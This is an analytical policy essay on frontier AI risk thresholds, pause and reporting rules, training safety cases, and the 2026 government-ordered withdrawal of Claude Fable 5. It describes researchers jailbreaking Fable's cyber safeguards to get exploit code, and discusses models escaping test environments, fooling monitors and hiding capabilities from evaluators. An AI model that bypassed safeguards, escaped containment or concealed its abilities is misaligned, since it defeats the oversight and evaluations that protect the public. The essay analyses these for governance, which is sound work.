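OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A Critical model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human help when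 connected to laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The framework's definitions contain no test scores or margins, and its requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in the newsletter ailabwatch, objected that the sections on safeguards generally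 don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

In practice, OpenAI has allowed for error. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof. Later that month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version. OpenAI also has a separate document for its duties in the EU and California, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Readers should therefore check which document a reported level for an OpenAI model comes from.

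Anthropic's current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. Its previous policy, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, divided the risk by who was getting the help. The lower threshold concerned people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, and the higher one state programmes with moderate resources. The new labels are easy to understand, but it is harder to tell how much help counts. In June 2026 Anthropic judged in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that a model which could significantly help well-resourced attackers had still not crossed CB-2.

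Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities that a model without protections would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. In version 3.0 of the company's framework, a model reaches the first level for weapons of mass destruction if its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, is the right quantity for a decision, but the definition includes no method for estimating it.

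The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is the easiest to check, because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that computing power is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and becomes less reliable as developers learn to train better models with the same amount. They would use it to set a minimum level of caution, and use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide the hardest cases. The EU takes roughly this approach, since crossing its threshold triggers duties to test and report but does not restrict the model.

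The EU's code of practice asks signatories to define risk tiers for each major risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though developers may also include a model's tendencies and estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached, which prevents a developer from describing only dangers it has already accepted. The developer chooses where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable.

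| Threshold | What is settled | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical | The kind of capability, the action and who decides | The score, the margin, and how good the safeguards must be |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Whether the weapon is known or novel | How much help counts, and whether Anthropic would pause if a rival were close |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | The attacker, the comparison and the severity of harm | How to measure expected harm |
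| The classified US cyber threshold | Who decides, and what access the government may then receive | The measure, the margin, and whether better safeguards could take a model off the list |
| The EU's computing threshold | The measure and the duties that follow | Whether the model is in fact dangerous |
| The EU code's risk tiers | That tiers must be measurable, with one still unreached | Where the tiers lie and what risk is acceptable |

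Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework at the time scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as a pause, and they often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

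Toh and Jain compare three options for who decides which threshold a model has reached. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators have more authority but are slow, and their thresholds tend to be coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body that certifies each model based on published tests. The NSA's role in the United States is closest to that of a regulator, although its tests are secret.

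OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposed thresholds that all developers would share. These would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models.

Perplexity has serious problems as a shared measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model can break into a network. Like computing power,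 it would be more useful for deciding when to test a model than whether to release it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

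The argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while a rival was close behind, the rival would carry on, and the most advanced model might then belong to a company that took fewer precautions, and that Anthropic would have less influence over the industry.

Critics saw the change as a serious retreat, and Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. If every developer will pause only when it is well ahead, nobody will pause in a close race, however dangerous the models are. A company's lead is also hard to verify because rivals keep their best models private.

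OpenAI's framework, updated in 2025, similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Both companies slowed some of their work later in 2026, but a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide for itself when the danger is over.

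A pause by one company may achieve little if others continue, which is a reasonable argument for making pauses conditional on what rivals agree to do. But Anthropic could still have kept a firm pledge to pause for dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model that might escape during training, because stopping the run protects people whatever competitors do.

### Why reporting should come before pausing

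A developer should tell its leaders, and in serious cases the government, about a dangerous ability well before that ability is strong enough to justify a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a "significant buffer" between the level of ability that should be reported and the level that justifies a pause. She was writing about a hypothetical project run by the US government, but her reasons apply equally to private companies.

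The reporting level should be lower than the pausing level, mainly because abilities can grow quickly and unexpectedly. For example, Mythos Preview failed UK AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems, but a newer version had completed it by the following month. If the two levels were the same, officials might hear nothing until a pause was already due, leaving them no time to repeat the test, warn the owners of vulnerable systems or prepare for the decision. The gap also allows for weak elicitation, because a model that seems to be just below the pausing level may already be above it.

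In the specimen case, the developer might report any genuine takeover of the test network, restrict the model if its success rate could exceed 10%, and pause further training if the model also takes over networks with working defences. Under these illustrative thresholds, the government would learn of the first takeover long before anyone considered a pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require staff to report whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list, at regular intervals such as every three months, and whenever effective computing grows by a set amount. Effective computing counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing. The scheduled reports matter because a list can't include dangers nobody has thought of.

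Urgent findings need a faster route to top officials. One precedent is CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The reporting threshold should not be too low, though, because officials who receive an alarm about every new AI model will start to ignore the alarms.

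### A rule for acting on uncertain evidence

Once a threshold is set, a developer still has to decide how sure it must be that a model has crossed it. That depends on how harmful it would be to wrongly conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, or that it hasn't. The rule below is standard decision theory, and all the numbers in the example are illustrative.

Suppose that restricting a model costs an amount *C*, in lost sales and lost benefits to users. If the model is dangerous, restricting it avoids harm *H*. If the probability of danger is *p*, releasing the model without restrictions has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. The developer should therefore restrict it when:

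*p* > *C* / *H*

If the harm avoided is 20 times the loss caused by the restriction, the developer should restrict the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/20, or 5%.

A test changes that probability through Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how likely danger seemed before the test, and the posterior odds describe how likely it seems afterwards. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the observed result from a dangerous model, divided by the chance of getting it from a safe one.

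Suppose that 10% of models like this one are dangerous, and that the test raises a false alarm for 5% of safe models. If the test detects 70% of dangerous models, it misses 30%, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 0.32 gives posterior odds of 0.035, which is a probability of 3.4%. The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary models, of which 100 are dangerous:

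| | Test that detects 70% | Test that detects 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Chance that a model which passed is dangerous | 30/885 = 3.4% | 60/915 = 6.6% |
| Decision, if the limit is 5% | Release | Restrict |

Both evaluators could report that they found no dangerous capability, yet only one result permits release. With these figures, a negative result permits release only if the test detects more than 55% of dangerous models. A developer that wants to rely on a negative result therefore needs a rough idea of how often the test detects dangerous models. Evaluators can estimate this by running the test on models known to have the capability but trained to hide it.

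A positive result from the better test raises the probability of danger from 10% to 61%, and a positive result from the weaker test raises it to 47%, so the developer should restrict the model in both cases. It should also restrict an untested model, because the prior of 10% is already above the limit.

The prior probability that a model is dangerous can matter as much as the test. If the developer had started at 20%, because the previous model came close to the threshold, a negative result from the better test would leave a 7.3% probability of danger, which is too high for release. A second test can help. Two negative results from tests that each detect 40% of dangerous models would leave 4.2%, but only if the tests' errors are independent, which is unlikely if both teams use the same harness.

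"Dangerous" here means that releasing the model without restrictions would lead to severe harm. In the example case, the uncertainty is whether criminals could get past the safeguards and do serious damage with the model's proven ability. Testing the safeguards would be more useful than more runs on the same network, which would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

### Different decisions need different evidence

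The rule gives different results for different actions because the actions bring different losses and benefits. In the table below, the loss from restricting a new model for a few months is 1, and the other illustrative figures are multiples of it.

| Action | Cost | Harm avoided if the danger is real | Act if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a finding in confidence | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
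| Keep a model's weights private | 1 | 60 | 1.7% |
| Restrict a new model | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Pause a training run | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Withdraw a model in use | 3 | 12 | 25% |

A developer needs fairly little evidence to restrict a new model, because few people depend on it yet and the restriction can be lifted later. Publishing the weights requires much stronger evidence of safety, because the developer cannot recall them or repair a safeguard afterwards. Toh and Jain cite research in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter open model with less than $200 of computing. Under the figures above, a developer could sell access to a model with a 3.4% probability of danger through its own service, but should keep the weights private.

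Pausing a training run often needs more evidence than restricting a model, because the developer can still restrict the model before release. The pause only avoids harm that might happen during training or internal use. That harm is much larger if the model can reach the internet and might attack other companies. Raising its value in the table from 10 to 40 would lower the limit from 20% to 5%.

A very short pause causes little disruption, so it needs hardly any evidence. When its monitoring system raises its highest alarm, OpenAI puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

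Withdrawing a model that people already use disrupts customers who have built products on it, possibly including hospitals and security teams. It may also prevent less harm than restricting the model before release would have, because attackers have had time to use it. A developer should therefore usually want stronger evidence before withdrawing a model than before restricting a new one. Real attacks can provide that evidence quickly. The developer can limit the disruption by removing only the dangerous function or cutting off only unverified accounts.

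These limits are all below the 50% probability that a claimant needs in most civil lawsuits. That standard, "more likely than not", would be right only if the action did half as much harm as it prevented.

### Resuming, and the case for safety

Resuming training after an alarm takes more evidence of safety than starting it would have. Suppose a developer pauses training because a test suggests that the model might escape its controls. The test detects 70% of dangerous models and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the probability of danger was 10% before the test, it is now 61%. A negative result from an equally good, independent test lowers it to 33%, which is still above the table's 20% limit for a pause. A second negative result lowers it to 13%, and training can resume. Before the alarm, a single negative result would have lowered the probability from 10% to 3.4%.

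To end a pause, the developer usually has to change something, such as the training method or the controls around the model, and then show that the change worked. Waiting, or repeating a test until it gives the desired result, isn't enough. When deciding whether to extend the pause, the developer should count only future costs, since it can't recover the money it has already lost either way.

In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of good behaviour, but didn't publish how much evidence would be enough. The next month it proposed that developers work towards writing a safety case before each frontier training run. The proposal concerns reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

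Other safety-critical industries have long used structured arguments for safety, known as safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. If a safety case were required before training, a run would wait until its supporters had shown that the risk was acceptable, whereas the usual default is to go ahead unless somebody proves a danger.

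Stelling and colleagues summarise three forms such an argument can take. The developer can argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that the controls on it would prevent harm even if it had those abilities, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The developer in the specimen case can't use the first argument for network attacks, because its model has already taken over a network twice, so it would have to rely on the other two.

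The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a similar proposal, whose three pillars are alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would check training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find ways a model could get out, and keep tamper-proof records of what the model does. They would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which a training run could not proceed.

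Several senior managers, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, managers responsible for a run would also be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

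The three pillars reduce risk only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model will try something harmful during training, a 10% chance that it can get out of its test environment, and a 20% chance that the monitors will miss it. If these are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.6%. But a model clever enough to get out may also be clever enough to fool the monitors. If the monitors missed every escape, the chance would be 3%, five times as high. A safety case should therefore explain why a single weakness would not defeat several protections at once.

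OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought OpenAI's proposal would be a great improvement if fully carried out, but doubted that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes, and thought an attempt at harmful behaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This last suggestion is especially useful because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model, and a developer that records only successful attempts will underestimate the danger.

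OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it went to customers. That goes beyond the September proposal, which covered only training. The company also concluded that frontier training should run without live internet access. However, it wrote only that its internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and the managers who would hold vetoes under the September proposal all work for OpenAI. An outsider would need to see the safety cases to judge whether they ever change a decision.

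### Objections to the rule

A developer that releases or restricts a model is making an assumption about how much harm it could do, even though nobody can put an agreed figure on the harm from a cyberattack or a pandemic that hasn't happened. Releasing a model after the better test, with a 3.4% chance of danger, makes sense only if the harm avoided by restricting it is less than about 30 times the loss from restricting it. After the weaker test, the limit is about 15 times. People who put the harm anywhere between 50 and 500 times the loss can agree to restrict the model in both cases without agreeing on a number. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that a company that never states how much risk it accepts still reveals its tolerance through the safeguards it chooses, but in a form that outsiders find hard to check.

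The rule is less helpful when the possible harm is enormous. If that harm is 10,000 times the harm a restriction would cause, the developer should restrict the model whenever the probability of the greater harm exceeds 0.01%, and no current test could show that the risk is that low. The rule would then forbid every release. Further testing won't resolve this, so people should argue about whether the catastrophe is plausible and whether a restriction would prevent it.

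Delaying release also harms defenders, who could use the model to find and repair software flaws before attackers find them by other means. This belongs in the estimate of the harm from restriction. If it doubles that estimate, the limit in the example rises from 5% to 10%, and a model with a 6.6% chance of being dangerous could be released. But the developer can avoid much of this harm by giving defenders early access while keeping the model from the public. Since developers also profit from a wider release, they should support this argument for release with evidence, such as the number of serious flaws that defenders have repaired with the model.

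The argument that only risk beyond existing models should count is partly right. If criminals can already download a model that does the same thing, restricting a new one avoids little harm. If three-quarters of the harm would happen anyway, the harm avoided falls from 20 times the cost of restriction to five times, and the highest acceptable chance that the model is dangerous rises from 5% to 20%. The developer could then release a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous without testing it.

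Small increases in risk add up when each model is compared only with those already available. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high as at the start, although no single release looked alarming. Each developer could also use the others' models to excuse its own. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. But a fixed baseline doesn't show how much harm a restriction would avoid today, so decision-makers also need a current one. The fixed baseline should determine when a developer reports a danger and strengthens its safeguards, and the current one can inform the choice between restriction and release.

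The current comparison should also be with what attackers can get. In the example case, a downloadable model that could take over the same network would be a good reason to relax the restriction, but a rival's model limited to vetted customers would not, because most criminals don't have it.

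## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two of its models, and Anthropic shut both down for every customer. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been on public sale for three days. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The government issued it after learning that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and lifted it 18 days later.

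### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and got past its safeguards. The model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass that day,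 but added that the cyber abilities of other developers' models worried him too. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, an official told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Soon after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law can treat giving them a technology as sending it to their home country. Anthropic had no reliable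 way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users, including Americans.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the first round of talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

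### What each party knew

| Party | By the night of 12 June | By 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its own test results | The same, reviewed together with Anthropic and the government |
| US government | Amazon's report and warnings from other companies. It had also helped test Fable's safeguards before release, according to Anthropic | The joint review, and CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic |
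| Anthropic | A report that it believed was the basis for the order, its own tests before release, and a spoken explanation from officials | The joint review, and its own tests of the same tasks on other models |
| The public | Anthropic's statement and press reports | The text of Lutnick's letter and an outside expert's description of Amazon's report, but apparently no government assessment |

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the concern. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), confirms that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he was using. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard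 Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

When it complained, however, Anthropic had already reviewed what it believed to be the report in question, so it lacked the government's reasoning. Its own first account, on 12 June, was also incomplete. It described the finding as a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The exploit code appears only in its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

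The fullest official explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified to Congress. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its view. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, CAISI's findings are hard to reconcile with an emergency order, although officials could have thought even strong safeguards left too much risk.

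### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser, explained the government's position the day after the shutdown. New Kerala's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026) quotes his post. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had found a bypass, the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that Anthropic could hardly promote Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation and then dismiss a bypass that gave access to it. He said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable back on sale once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

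Officials also had a reason for treating Fable differently from its competitors. One told Axios that no other model matched Mythos's cyber ability. On this view, bypassing Fable's safeguards is more dangerous than the same bypass on a weaker model, because it gives access to greater capabilities. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) questions much of the order's legal basis but accepts that the public record gives some factual support to the government's finding of risk.

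The government may have had concerns beyond the bypass. It had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

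Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a similar claim from Semafor, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. Such a suspicion would still help explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well. Amazon's report alone was a weak reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted users, because they already had the less protected model and so had little use for a way around Fable's safeguards.

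### Whether the bypass justified a recall

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of attempts or describe the harness, so outsiders can't check how easily the weaker models succeeded.

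Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. More than 40 security specialists signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that other models had the same ability and that defenders needed it. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and signed the letter, had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her. She told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), that the researchers had used only publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted in their own code.

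Amazon's examples involved known or planted flaws, which weaker models could also be expected to find. Anthropic's comparison therefore shows that those examples were not dangerous, but not whether the same bypass would have let Fable find serious flaws that no other model could. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it has not published a test on harder targets. The government's question was reasonable, and CAISI could have tried to answer it before the order instead of afterwards.

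The parties also disagreed about the standard. Anthropic said that recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop new releases across the industry. That would be true if the government required safeguards that nobody could bypass, as some press reports claimed, because no developer is known to have such safeguards. But Sacks described a more modest demand, that Anthropic fix this bypass or withdraw the model until it had. A developer could accept that rule if the deadline allowed time for a repair, but the ninety minutes Anthropic was given did not.

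If weaker models could already do what Amazon demonstrated, withdrawing Fable prevented little harm, and it took a tool away from defenders. Restricting access by nationality made the remedy worse, because the letter would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable but barred a hospital's security team in Canada.

A government should sometimes act before it shares its evidence. If criminals were already using a bypass to break into banks, an afternoon of discussion could allow more break-ins, and the evidence might come from a secret source. Nothing in the public record suggests such an emergency in June. Since Anthropic already had Amazon's report, officials could have put their concern about the bypass in writing without revealing much. If their real concern was Chinese access to Mythos, secrecy would be easier to defend, but Anthropic could not fix a problem it had not been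 told about.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but thinks it should do so under a law with a transparent and fair process. The laws Lutnick used were poorly suited to this purpose. One provision concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The Commerce Department had also advised companies for years that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

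Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409. After June, a developer has good reason to comply even with an informal request, such as the one in September to withhold new models from UK AISI.

### What ended the dispute

Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the report and evidence together. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a determined attacker who used a different one.

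The classifier used in the repair also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Fable passes these to the weaker Opus 4.8. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* points out that this makes Fable harder to use for defence. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it maintains that Amazon's bypass allowed only requests within this margin. However, Anthropic's later list of blocked activities puts exploit development in a high-risk group, so the one demonstration of an exploit was at least close to something Fable was supposed to refuse.

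Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant bypasses quickly. It opened a reporting programme for outsiders on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the programme's terms as unusually open. Anyone can submit a bypass without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other developers whose models it affects, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, and it covers only cyber bypasses of Fable 5.

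It is unclear how much each of these steps mattered to the government. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable, but he did not publish the test it had passed. Earlier in the dispute, Axios quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking who suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough (quoted in Willison, 2026). The improved classifier was probably necessary for a deal, but outsiders can't tell whether it was sufficient.

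### Grading the bypass

The dispute was harder to settle because the two sides had no shared scale for how serious a bypass was. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a bypass on four criteria and combine the scores into a level. They may raise that level if it seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

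The grades below are estimates from the public record, not official scores.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Evidence about Amazon's bypass | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do much more than with tools already available | Weaker models produced the same results, according to Anthropic | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It worked on several flaws, all known or planted. No public evidence shows it working on a full attack | Probably low |
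| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique can quickly produce a working attack | Anthropic called the technique relatively simple, but Moussouris described a process with several stages | Uncertain |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Amazon found it within about two days of release and reported it privately | Low if it stayed private, higher if others could easily find it |

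If the bypass scores zero for capability gain, the grading ends and it is rated CJS-0, the lowest rating on the scale. On Anthropic's evidence, the US government forced a worldwide shutdown over a finding with that rating. But the rating depends almost entirely on the capability score. If the bypass also let Fable find flaws that other models cannot find, that score could be high and the other three criteria would count. Graders should therefore try the technique on harder targets before they enter a zero.

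Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A bypass that let a model discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same bypass would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Other bypasses will also score lower as the models available to everyone improve.

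A developer that grades bypasses of its own safeguards has an obvious reason to score them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft but want an independent clearinghouse to do the grading eventually. The clearinghouse would also warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, much as an American coordination centre has done for ordinary software flaws since 1988.

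### What a better procedure would have required

Anthropic and the government should have agreed before the release on what kind of bypass would lead to a repair, a restriction or a withdrawal. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and they had not objected. Without an agreed standard, the lack of objection gave Anthropic little protection.

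When Amazon found the bypass, it should have sent Anthropic and CAISI the same written report, including the exact model version, the targets and the failed attempts. A chief executive can raise an alarm quickly by calling the Treasury secretary, but a call is a poor way to convey technical evidence. Amazon should also have declared its financial interest in Anthropic.

Before the government acted, CAISI should have repeated the test on Fable and several weaker models, and then with harder flaws that were new to all of them. It could probably have done a first version over a weekend. In the meantime, Anthropic could have offered to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. This would have inconvenienced some customers for a few days but answered the complaint that the company wasn't taking the report seriously.

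When officials demanded a fix, they should have given Anthropic their reasons in writing, a chance to reply, and a deadline that matched the danger. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had done this, and whether the government had tested other developers' models against the same standard, in a letter of 18 June that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). A 90-minute deadline makes sense for a bypass that attackers are already using to do serious damage, but a few days would usually be enough for one that a trusted company has reported in confidence.

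If the government still wanted an order, it should have restricted the dangerous function instead of restricting users by nationality, and dealt with any concern about Mythos separately. The order should have expired after a week or two unless officials renewed it with new evidence. It should have named the person who could lift it and the test that Fable had to pass. Officials could have kept secret sources in a classified annex and published the rest.

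When the controls ended, CAISI should have published its findings on the old and new safeguards, leaving out the details of the bypass. The next developer to receive such a call would then know what the government considers dangerous and what repair it considers sufficient.

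## Restricted releases and training pauses in 2026

The US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market, but OpenAI and Anthropic themselves made most of the year's other decisions to restrict or pause their models. In nearly every case, the company that decided also held most of the evidence.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to approved organisations because of the model's cyber abilities. These organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Outsiders could check the evidence better than in most later cases because UK AISI ran its own tests, including on the mock company network, and published the results that month.

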